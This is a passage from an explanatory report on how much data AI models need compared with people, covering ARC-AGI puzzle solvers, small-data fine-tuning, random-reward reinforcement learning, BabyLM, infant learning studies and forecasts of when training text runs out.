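3. The training program counts the bits needed to specify the noise and to correct the network's predictions for the known cells.
4. It adjusts the noise distribution and the parameters to reduce that total, and repeats the process 2,000 times.

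In symbols, the training minimises

KL(noise used ‖ pure noise) + Σ log₂ 1/p(known cell)

where KL measures how many bits it takes to steer the noise away from pure chance. Nothing scores the missing grid, so the network fills it in with whatever follows from the description it has found.

The formula does not count the parameters, which would take up about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits each. A puzzle with four pairs of full-sized grids needs only about 24,000 bits. The network could therefore memorise the grids in its parameters without adding to the total, but Liao and Gu's design makes this difficult. By default, the network treats all examples, colours, rotations and reflections alike, so anything specific to one of them has to come from the noise, which the formula does count.

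In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to their position in the grid. After 50 training steps, CompressARC had copied the lines between the boxes, and by step 350 it was giving most boxes the right colours. Liao and Gu then examined the noise and found that it stored little more than the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions.

An ordinary image network, also trained only on the puzzle it was solving, solved just 0.75% of the evaluation set. CompressARC's advantage therefore comes from its training objective and its design, which includes special operations for tasks such as shifting a pattern by one cell. Liao and Gu used the 400 training puzzles to help choose these operations, though the network didn't use those puzzles when solving others. More compute would probably not overcome the design's limits, because longer training doesn't add an operation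 that the network lacks. For example, CompressARC can extend a pattern over a short distance but not a long one.

### Learning from other puzzles

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1. The model keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad, and repeatedly passes both through the same two-layer network. This uses more compute without adding parameters that could memorise the data. With only 1,000 training puzzles, replacing four layers with two and repeating them more often raised the score on hard Sudoku puzzles from 79.5% to 87.4%. Doubling the repetition again gave a slightly lower score.

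The ARC-AGI-1 training set had 960 puzzles, including the demonstration pairs of the evaluation puzzles but not their answers. A program made 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. Training the network on these nearly one million versions took about three days on four data-centre chips.

When it answers, the model receives only an input grid and a label for the puzzle, not the demonstration pairs. It must have learned during training which rule goes with that label, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without further training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy fell to zero when researchers replaced the label with a blank or random one.

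Such a model seems to learn most of what it needs from the puzzle it is trying to solve. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested this in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model's predecessor, scored 31% when trained only on the evaluation puzzles and 41% when trained on 560 others as well. Making 30 copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 lowered its score by only about 4%.

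Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated each puzzle as a picture and scored 54.5% with a model of 18 million parameters. Combining several models raised the score to 60.4%, about the average reported for people. They trained on the 400 training puzzles, then trained again on each new puzzle for about 70 seconds. But they also used newly generated examples of the training puzzles, which brought the total to about 400,000 pairs. These examples came from RE-ARC, a collection of programs by Michael Hodel, who had to work out the rules of all 400 puzzles himself to write them.

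| System | What it trained on | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | The puzzle in hand | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle in hand | 20% |
| Predecessor of the Tiny Recursive Model | 400 evaluation puzzles, with altered copies | 31% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 960 puzzles, with 1,000 altered copies of each | 44.6% |
| Hu and colleagues' single model | About 400,000 pairs, then the puzzle in hand | 54.5% |
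| OpenAI's o3 (2024) | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |

All the small systems rely on their designers' knowledge of the puzzles. Training on altered copies of the puzzles teaches a network that a rule usually still holds when the colours change or the puzzle is rotated, and CompressARC's symmetries do much the same. Hu and colleagues also built into their model the assumptions that neighbouring cells belong together and that a shape keeps its identity when it moves or grows. The most extreme case is a program that searched through combinations of rules written by people. It solved 40% of a private set of puzzles without any training.

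These assumptions work because ARC puzzles resemble one another. None of the small systems can do anything except solve these puzzles. They show that a system can learn a narrow skill from very little data if someone builds in the right prior, but not where a learner could get a prior for law, medicine and conversation without a large amount of data.

### The same kind of puzzle after pretraining

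A pretrained model starts with a much broader prior. The o3 score in the table comes from a different, partly hidden set of puzzles, and OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public training puzzles. The comparison also mixes the effects of pretraining with those of larger networks and more compute. Even so, newer pretrained models do much better than o3, and the small systems do poorly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from 2025. CompressARC scores about 4% on it, according to ARC Prize, and the Tiny Recursive Model scores 7.8%.

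ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore to discover the goal and what each action does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with software that carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Low scores on this test can therefore reflect what a model can remember between moves as well as how quickly it learns.

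Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so it learned these games from less experience than people did. Compute contributed to this. With the simpler software, raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. The total bill fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model solved games in fewer actions. The extra reasoning replaced some of the exploration, but the model had already trained on a vast amount of data.

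### A thousand examples, or one

Developers can also change a pretrained model's parameters with a small number of new examples. Two projects tried this in early 2025 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The s1 team collected 59,000 questions, chose 1,000 that were difficult and varied, and trained the model on worked solutions written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics exam, rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the team made it think for longer. Training on all 59,000 questions gave about the same results as the chosen 1,000, while 1,000 random ones gave only 37%. (The exam has 30 questions, so each one is worth more than three points.)

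The LIMO team trained a model on 817 carefully selected examples, and it scored 57% on the same exam. An older Qwen model of the same size scored only about 10% after similar training. The newer model had much better pretraining, so the 817 examples evidently worked by building on what it had already learned. The team's explanation is that a model with enough mathematical knowledge needs only a few demonstrations of how to use it.

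*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes training a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single problem, using a verifier to reward correct answers. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,200 problems. A later version of the paper estimates that all but 8.6 percentage points of this gain came from presenting answers in the expected format.

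The model kept improving on other problems after it had practically mastered its training problem. The researchers conclude that the ability was "already buried in the base model".

### Random rewards

If training mostly brings out existing ability, it might work even when the rewards are wrong. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty verifiers, reports that this raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Meta's Llama models or the open OLMo2 models, and made some of them worse.

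The review describes three competing explanations. One, from Shao's team, is based on clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the probability of a token. Without clipping, random rewards should push the model equally in all directions and cancel out, but clipping leaves a net push towards whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen often solves problems by writing code, which works well for it, and random rewards made it do so more often.

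Another explanation is contamination: the model saw the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation and proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's listed training sources include none of the contaminated test sets. It adds that the model is very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, which can make its starting score look low and the improvement look large.

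The remaining explanation is that strong models benefit more in general. As evidence, the review cites gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and an estimate that clipping has too small an effect to matter. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much ability a model already has. In one test, the researchers trained an OLMo-2 model on questions made of random tokens. The results depended sharply on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a mathematics problem. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so that instruction could only have made the model use something it had already learned. In another, they trained two versions of a model on identical outputs with identical random rewards, and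 one changed more than the other, so the effect of such training evidently depends on the starting model.

### Teaching or drawing out

These results show that some gains from reinforcement learning involve no new learning about the task, but others are harder to explain that way. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in its pretraining text. Rewarding correct answers improved the model steadily, random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse. After training with correct rewards, the model did better than the original model's best result in 16 attempts. This suggests that training did more than help it choose among answers it already produced fairly often. But a Llama model did not pass the same mark even with correct rewards, so the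 starting model mattered here too.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory that had been open for decades. If the proof is new, the model cannot have retrieved it from its training text, which is evidence against the idea that trained models only recall stored answers. But the result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning, pretraining, or a long search each contributed.

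Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof about 60% of the time. The model could already do every step, so the training made existing abilities more reliable. But to a user who makes only a few attempts, the model would seem to have learned to prove something it couldn't prove before.

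Neither side's evidence suggests that a model could do without pretraining. If later training only brings out abilities the model already has, those abilities must all come from pretraining. Even if later training also adds new abilities, it still needs a model that sometimes succeeds. With such a model, one example can be enough to start learning, and much of the further improvement comes from compute.

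### Learning from the prompt

A pretrained model can also learn a task without any change to its parameters. If a prompt defines an invented notation and gives three worked examples, a good model will usually apply it correctly to a fourth. This is called in-context learning, and it became well known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. The model uses earlier tokens to predict each new one, so the examples directly influence its predictions. Pretraining teaches this because documents have their own patterns, such as a table's layout or an author's abbreviations, and a model predicts the rest of a document better if it picks up those patterns quickly.

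One way to understand the process is as a choice among rules the model already considers possible:

P(answer | examples) = Σ P(answer | rule) × P(rule | examples)

Each example in the prompt shifts probability towards rules that fit it. If pretraining has left the model with a good set of likely rules, two or three examples may be enough to pick one out. If the right rule is missing from the set, more examples won't help much.

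Some researchers argue that a pretrained network learning a new task from a few examples is the fair counterpart of a person learning a new skill. An adult who learns a card game in ten minutes already understands turns, rules and winning, so it makes little sense to compare those ten minutes with training a network from random weights. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists in-context learning and learning an unknown language from a book among the like-for-like comparisons in which networks learn from little data about as well as people do.

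In 2024, Google tested whether its Gemini 1.5 Pro model could learn to translate Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, from a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in its prompt. The model translated into Kalamang almost as well as a person who had studied the same materials, but was clearly worse than that person at translating from Kalamang. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found, using smaller models, that nearly all the benefit came from the translated examples rather than the explanations of grammar. A person would presumably make more use of the explanations.

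*The data black hole at the center of AI* counters that models still need a lot of training to learn new skills, even after pretraining. Developers pay specialists to demonstrate tasks as ordinary as turning old documents into polished Word files, and a model practises each task far more than a student, who might work through a textbook problem once or twice. If models could learn such work from a manual and a few examples, developers would have much less reason to buy so much training material.

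Developers may buy more examples than a model needs, however. They want a skill to work reliably for millions of users with different documents and instructions, so extra examples may be worth paying for even if each adds little. The s1 results suggest that a well-chosen sixtieth of a data set can sometimes train a model about as well as the whole set. But the skill in s1 was mathematics, which pretraining text covers thoroughly. Few people write down every step of tidying a document, so pretraining may prepare a model much less well for that kind of work.

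In-context learning is also temporary. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so what the model learned is lost with the prompt unless software saves the model's notes. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much can depend on that software, even within a single game. A person keeps a new skill and builds the next one on it, while developers still have to retrain a model to make a skill permanent. Patel's comparison is therefore stronger for skills that a learner has to retain and combine over months than for skills it can pick up and use in a single session.

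## How much data a person needs, and why the comparison is disputed

People are the only known learners that become generally competent on a few hundred million words. They show that this little data can be enough, but not that more compute would make it enough for a machine, because nobody knows how much of a person's success comes from computation. The usual example is driving, which a teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with the company's self-driving software, and a person still has to supervise it. Whether 20 hours is the right number to compare with those miles depends on what the teenager had learned before the first lesson.

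### Counting the words

At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person awake for 16 hours a day takes in 32,000 words a day, nearly 12 million a year and 210 million by the age of 18. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues used recordings of young children to estimate in 2017 that children under four hear only a few million words a year from adults. At that rate, a child would hear tens of millions by the age of 12. The organisers of the BabyLM contest use 100 million as a round figure for the number of words a child has heard by about that age.

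Children start to speak in sentences long before that. The Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers can do this after 10 to 30 million words, but that with 30 million words GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, becomes "a nonsense generator" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). Frank (2023) also pointed out that by middle childhood people quickly master new games and devices, using far less data than even the smallest language models that can learn from examples in a prompt.

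The K2-Horizon models' 22 trillion tokens are roughly 16 trillion words, which gives these ratios:

| Human reference point | Words | K2-Horizon's text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| First sentences, low estimate | 10 million | 1.6 million |
| First sentences, high estimate | 30 million | 550,000 |
| BabyLM's figure for a child of about 12 | 100 million | 160,000 |
| Patel's figure for an adult | 200 million | 82,000 |

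The top rows are unfair to the models because toddlers can't write code or answer questions about tax law. The bottom row is fairer, but even an adult knows much less than K2-Horizon about most subjects.

Better counts of what children hear should soon be available. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes recordings of 17 infants in 15 American homes, made for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. *The First 1000 Days*, a related preprint, pairs each child's speech input with a simulated learner.

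### What models learn from 100 million words

Since 2023, the BabyLM contest has tested how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child encounters. The current rules, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), limit training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers' own collection includes 28 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 22 million from film subtitles.

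The contest has no compute limit, but since 2025 a model may make only about ten passes over its text. The organisers introduced this rule after finding that 2024 entries with more compute tended to do better. They considered hundreds of repetitions unlike anything a child experiences, and they didn't want well-funded teams to win by repeating the text more often. They didn't limit compute, partly because they doubt that entries use more than a child's brain does.

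*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official tests. BLiMP shows a model pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world in a similar way. Other tests compare models with people's reading times and with the ages at which children learn particular words.

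BabyLM models do well on grammar. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the first winners beat Meta's Llama 2 on the contest's tests, although Llama 2 had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. After training on 100 million words, it got about 86% of BLiMP's pairs right, close to the 89% for individual people. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word category also learned to fill in hidden words, and adjusted which words were hidden during training. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate Chinese contest that drew 18 teams, where the best average score on the language-understanding tests was 61 out of 100.

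Knowledge of the world is much harder to learn from so little text. GPT-BERT scored only about 58% on EWoK, where guessing gets 50%. This is probably because nearly every sentence contains evidence about grammar, while a particular fact about objects or people may appear only a few times in 100 million words. Gul and colleagues also say that models of this size have trouble learning new tasks from examples in a prompt, as a ten-year-old does when someone explains a game. Frank's "nonsense generator" is compatible with the high BLiMP scores, since a model can assign higher probability to grammatical sentences without being able to write a sensible paragraph.

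Making the training more like childhood hasn't helped much. Deep Paper's *The Data Gap* summarises an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2 on 29 million words from different sources. Real speech to children worked less well than artificial dialogues, and BabyLM's mixture worked best. BabyLM entrants who arranged their text from easy to hard also gained little.

*BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) invited entries that learn by interacting with a teacher model. None of them beat the best models trained only on text, and no entry trained on both text and images beat the organisers' baselines. The best version in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) scored 56% on BLiMP, against 72% for the baseline, though some versions got better at keeping track of objects in a story.

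### Learning from a child's camera

Text leaves out what a child sees when someone says a word. In 2024, researchers at New York University trained a model on recordings from a head-mounted camera that a boy named Sam wore on and off from the age of six months until after his second birthday. The recordings totaled more than 600,000 video frames and about 37,500 utterances, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. The model learned which words and images tended to occur together. It could then match words such as "ball" and "cat" to pictures more often than not, as Science News' *How do babies learn words?* (2024) reports.

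The 61 hours of footage covered about 1% of Sam's waking hours, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Learns Language Like a Child*. A general learning method can evidently pick up some word meanings from very little experience, without the built-in rules about words that some linguists think children need. But conversation requires much more than naming a ball, and a two-year-old also asks for the ball and looks for it when it rolls out of sight.

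*EgoBabyVLM* (2026), a project that includes Frank, tests models on this kind of recording more systematically. Models that learn from captioned web images do poorly with a child's view, partly because adults often talk about things the child isn't looking at. The researchers tested each model's vocabulary and grammar using words from its training data, so that it wouldn't lose marks for words it had never seen. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish article based on a report in *Wired*, puts the footage at about a thousand hours. It also cites Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who thinks current models find patterns well but don't develop common sense or physical reasoning the way a baby does.

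### Whether the senses supply the missing data

A common explanation is that people learn from much more than words. In 2024 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who long worked at Meta, estimated that a child takes in about 1,150 terabytes of visual data in four years, compared with 20 terabytes of text for a large language model. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second for each fibre and by the 16,000 hours a child is awake in that time.

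This figure is probably too high. Measurements in guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes. A 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, used the lower rate, allowed for the overlap between the two eyes, and estimated that a person receives about 300 terabytes of visual data by the age of 12. That is still about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text.

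*The data black hole at the center of AI* puts a person's total input, including the senses, at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At four bits per token, the LessWrong figure would be 600 trillion tokens, which is thousands of times more. The estimates differ mainly because sensory input is redundant. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern argues that the raw rate is meaningless because most of what a person sees is predictable from the moment before, and that an image contains only a few hundred or thousand tokens' worth of information. A person is awake for about 380 million seconds by age 18. One new 300-token image every second would add up to about 110 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range.

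Patel, Byrnes and Gwern all point to blind and deafblind people as evidence against the sensory explanation. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, yet people blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else. If the volume of sensory data explained human learning, people with a hundredth of it should be at a severe disadvantage. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through signs spelled into her hand and earned a university degree.

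Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far less language than his 200 million words. This is weaker evidence, since a child whose parents sign fluently can take in a great deal of language. The argument from blindness doesn't rule out a need for some experience of the world. Keller still had touch, and a child may need to feel water more than to see it from many angles. The argument also doesn't apply to driving, where years of watching things move are directly useful.

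### What evolution could have supplied

Another explanation treats evolution as the human equivalent of pretraining, but the size of the human genome limits how much this can explain. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters, which takes two bits to store, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which is the file size if each letter takes a full byte.) At 16 bits per parameter, that is enough to store a model with only 375 million parameters. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. That is about 17,000 for every bit in the genome, so the genome can't store the strength of each connection the way a file stores a trained model's parameters.

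The genome could still contain a very good starting point. Patel thinks evolution found something like the training program's settings and its loss functions, which define what the brain tries to improve at, while the connections themselves form during life. Such information can be short and still greatly reduce the data needed. In the switch puzzle, the hint that exactly ten switches matter takes only about ten bits to state, but it makes about 900 examples unnecessary. The genome also holds about six times as many bits as the 200 million words a child hears, which contain roughly a billion, though much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

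Inborn drives such as curiosity are one candidate for what the genome supplies. DeepMind's program Agent57, which received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, including several where ordinary programs almost never find a reward. But it needed billions of frames of play, so curiosity solved its exploration problem without letting it learn from as little data as a person does. Byrnes, who writes often about the brain's rewards, doubts that inborn drives explain much of the gap.

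Gwern doubts that people inherit much detailed knowledge. Some prey animals can walk within hours of birth, which shows that genes can encode a complicated skill, but a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours to start crawling. Human brains also look like enlarged versions of other primates' brains, and researchers have not found major new mutations that would explain human intelligence.

### What a learner already knows

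Prior knowledge greatly affects how fast people learn, wherever it comes from. Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a simple video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids monsters and collects a key. People usually finished it in under two minutes. The researchers then made versions that hid familiar cues by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks, using misleading textures to disguise which surfaces a player could stand on, or turning the whole game on its side.

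When the researchers hid the main visual cues about objects at the same time, people took over 20 minutes. They explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising sequences of moves. A reinforcement learning program, tested on a smaller version, was hardly affected when objects became unrecognisable, because it had no prior knowledge of what things like ladders were for. It did slow down when objects with the same function no longer looked similar.

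The experiment measures how much prior knowledge helps, but it can't separate what people inherited from what they learned as children. Even in the hardest version, people kept many useful expectations, such as that objects persist and that pressing a key moves something. In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues took the opposite approach and built assumptions about objects, physics and goals into a program, which learned Atari-style games about as quickly as people did. This shows how much the right assumptions help, but the program was not a neural network, so the result doesn't show that a network could acquire those assumptions from little data.

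The driving comparison depends heavily on whether a person's prior knowledge is counted. At 30 miles an hour, 20 hours of practice cover 600 miles, and Tesla's 10 billion miles are about 17 million times as many. But a 16-year-old has also spent some 93,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. At the same speed, Tesla's miles take roughly 330 million hours to drive, about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours. This is within Patel's range of three to four orders of magnitude.

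Even that ratio is uncertain, because a company may learn from only a small part of the miles its cars drive. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has driven about 200 million miles without a driver, which is only around 70 childhoods, but it also trains on billions of simulated miles. Self-driving companies also have to meet a higher standard than teenagers, since the public tolerates new teenage drivers crashing far more often than experienced ones.

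Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with a self-driving company's entire data set, but he thinks a fair comparison would still favour the brain. He argues that no general learning program today could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive from 30 hours of instruction. If one existed, somebody would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

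The LessWrong author attributes much of this to the car's computer. Tesla's widely deployed version has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain has more than 4,000 times as many. A smaller model needs more data to perform as well. The author gives a 60% chance that a vastly larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience, which is still much more practice than a teenager gets.

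### Whether a bigger network would be enough

The brain is 10 to 30 times larger than the biggest language models, according to unofficial estimates of their size, so the same argument applies to them. Evolution could add synapses but couldn't lengthen childhood indefinitely, so it would make sense for the brain to combine a very large network with little data.

Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. In 2021, researchers needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, which suggests that the brain's advantage is larger. Byrnes replies that much of the neuron's detail may do nothing useful. For comparison, engineers describe a transistor with 22 parameters, although in a computer it only has to switch on and off. Whatever the right number for a synapse, the Chinchilla formula implies that even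 an infinitely large model would need at least about an eighth of the data.

Gwern hypothesises that this formula describes only networks that learn mainly by memorising. He starts from a phenomenon called grokking. A small network trained on simple arithmetic first memorises its examples and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, with pressure to keep the parameters small, the network sometimes switches to a real method for doing the sums and begins to get new ones right.

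Gwern suggests that a language model with around 100 trillion parameters might do something similar with 100 million words. Its trainers would repeatedly raise the learning rate to push it out of solutions based on memorising, then lower it to let it settle. The model would perform badly for most of its training and, like people, remember few facts, but it would end up understanding more. Developers usually abandon runs that look bad, which could explain why nobody has found such a model by accident.

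Enough compute exists for a first test. One pass over 100 million words with 100 trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, so 50 passes would take about as much as training the dense K2-Horizon model. Storing and updating so many parameters would be harder. The evidence so far is mixed. Stanford's experiments confirmed that oversized models need much stronger regularisation than usual, but with it, their loss levelled off instead of suddenly dropping. But those models were about 70,000 times smaller than the one Gwern proposes and used a different training schedule. Some facts about brains also fit poorly with the idea that size is what matters. Gwern himself notes that brain volume has only a modest relation to intelligence among people, and that children who lose half their brain early in life can develop surprisingly well.

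### Curiosity and choice

A child can also choose what to learn. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, presents a framework by Caroline Rowland and colleagues, who think children outpace AI because of how they learn from information rather than how much they get. Gert Westermann, a team member, stresses in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* that children take an active part in a social and physical world.

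In theory, active learning, in which the learner chooses its own examples, can greatly reduce the data needed. Someone looking for a word in a dictionary can halve the remaining pages with each look, which is far faster than opening it at random. The measured gains are smaller. Digital Trends' *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers* describes an experiment at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology with simulated robots that learned to follow commands such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Robots that also received a reward for meeting something surprising learned in about half the time. Gwern doubts that children choose especially well, since they will happily watch the same video hundreds of times. Active learning may matter more for driving, where a learner who has trouble with roundabouts can practise them.

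### Whether the brain has a better algorithm

If none of these explanations is enough, the brain may learn by a better method. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* summarises a March 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, LeCun and Jitendra Malik to combine learning by observation with learning by action, and to add a third system that decides when to use each. Engineers currently make that decision when they design a training run, whereas a toddler switches between watching and trying without help.

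Byrnes believes the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning with a learned world model that nobody yet knows how to build. He guesses that human-level AI could run, and even be trained, on a single gaming graphics card. He bases this guess mostly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, rather than on how little data it uses.

Gwern and the LessWrong author see little sign that the brain uses a secret learning rule. Researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow, and all work about as well as ordinary gradient training or worse. This counts against a breakthrough from a better learning rule, but Byrnes is talking about the organisation of the whole system, which could be very different even if the rule for adjusting each connection is no better.

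Estimates of the brain's computation give his side some support. In a 2020 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is probably enough to match the brain's abilities. Over 18 years, that comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the compute used to train the smallest K2-Horizon model. Even at 100 times that rate, a person would use less compute than the largest AI training runs. If these estimates are roughly right, people learn from less data without using more computation during their lives, so extra compute can't explain how they manage with less data.

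### Four positions

| | Main explanation of the gap | Would more compute close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | People learn along a different scaling curve | Not with current methods |
| Byrnes | The brain uses a much better method, which researchers have yet to find | No, and the new method would need little compute |
| LessWrong author | Unfair comparisons, small models, and known techniques that nobody has fully combined | Mostly, along with better use of those techniques |
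| Gwern | Networks are too small and training favours memorising | Possibly, if developers train far larger networks in a different way |

The LessWrong author and Byrnes disagree less than it may seem. The author concedes that a few ideas are missing, especially for building world models that keep learning during use, but expects them to resemble existing methods and to need a lot of compute. Byrnes grants that the brain could in principle be an enormous version of today's networks, but thinks the evidence from neuroscience is against it.

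The savings that researchers have measured don't explain the whole gap. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would need about 1,400 times a person's words to match the dense K2-Horizon model. Dividing that by the 13-fold saving from the Slowrun contest and the twofold saving from curiosity still leaves a factor of about 50, even though this counts some of the gains twice. But BabyLM models have nearly closed the gap in grammar, so the disagreement is mostly about the abilities they lack, such as common sense and learning a new task from an explanation.

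Driving would be a good test of those abilities. Researchers could give a general learning system the equivalent of a childhood's experience, with as much compute as it could use, and then 20 hours of driving practice. Patel and Byrnes would expect today's methods to fail, however large the network. No one has tried this at anything like that scale.

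## What developers do, and what forecasters infer

Models need a lot of data, and most AI companies have responded by increasing both compute and data. A few start-ups are now trying instead to build models that learn more like people, from less data.

### How much text models use

Developers of openly released models usually publish the number of tokens they trained on. The table adds figures for older models, taken from *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025), to the 2026 figures given earlier.

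| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | About 1.8 trillion (2 trillion by Meta's count) |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| K2-Horizon, larger models | 2026 | 21.9 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

The highest published count rose nine- or tenfold between 2023 and 2024, but less than twofold over the next two years. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish their counts, so the most capable models may not have followed this pattern. Patel's range for frontier models extends to hundreds of trillions. Developers' totals usually include repeated text, whereas Our World in Data (2026) counts each piece of data once, even if it is repeated during training.

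Compute has grown much faster than the supply of text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 4.1-fold annual growth in compute for notable models, a little below Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold for frontier language models. The amount of text on an average web page and the number of internet users each grow by 2% to 4% a year. If the total supply of text grows by 3% a year, it will be about 16% larger after five years, while compute will have grown more than a thousandfold at either estimated rate.

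### When the text might run out

The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In a revised version, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) moved the most likely date to 2028, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032. They had learned that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models can reuse text several times without much loss.

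Their estimate of the supply has four steps:

1. Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages, and an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text.
2. At four bytes per token, that is more than 400 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median is 510 trillion.
3. Between 10% and 40% of the text is good enough to use.
4. Repeated passes make the usable text worth three to five times as much.

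These ranges give about 150 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and the team's central estimate is 300 trillion. *DataComp-LM* offers a check on part of that estimate. The project extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where Villalobos and colleagues had estimated 130 trillion, with a range of 100 to 260 trillion. The real supply may therefore be somewhat larger than the central estimate of 300 trillion, which would delay the date by a few months to a year.

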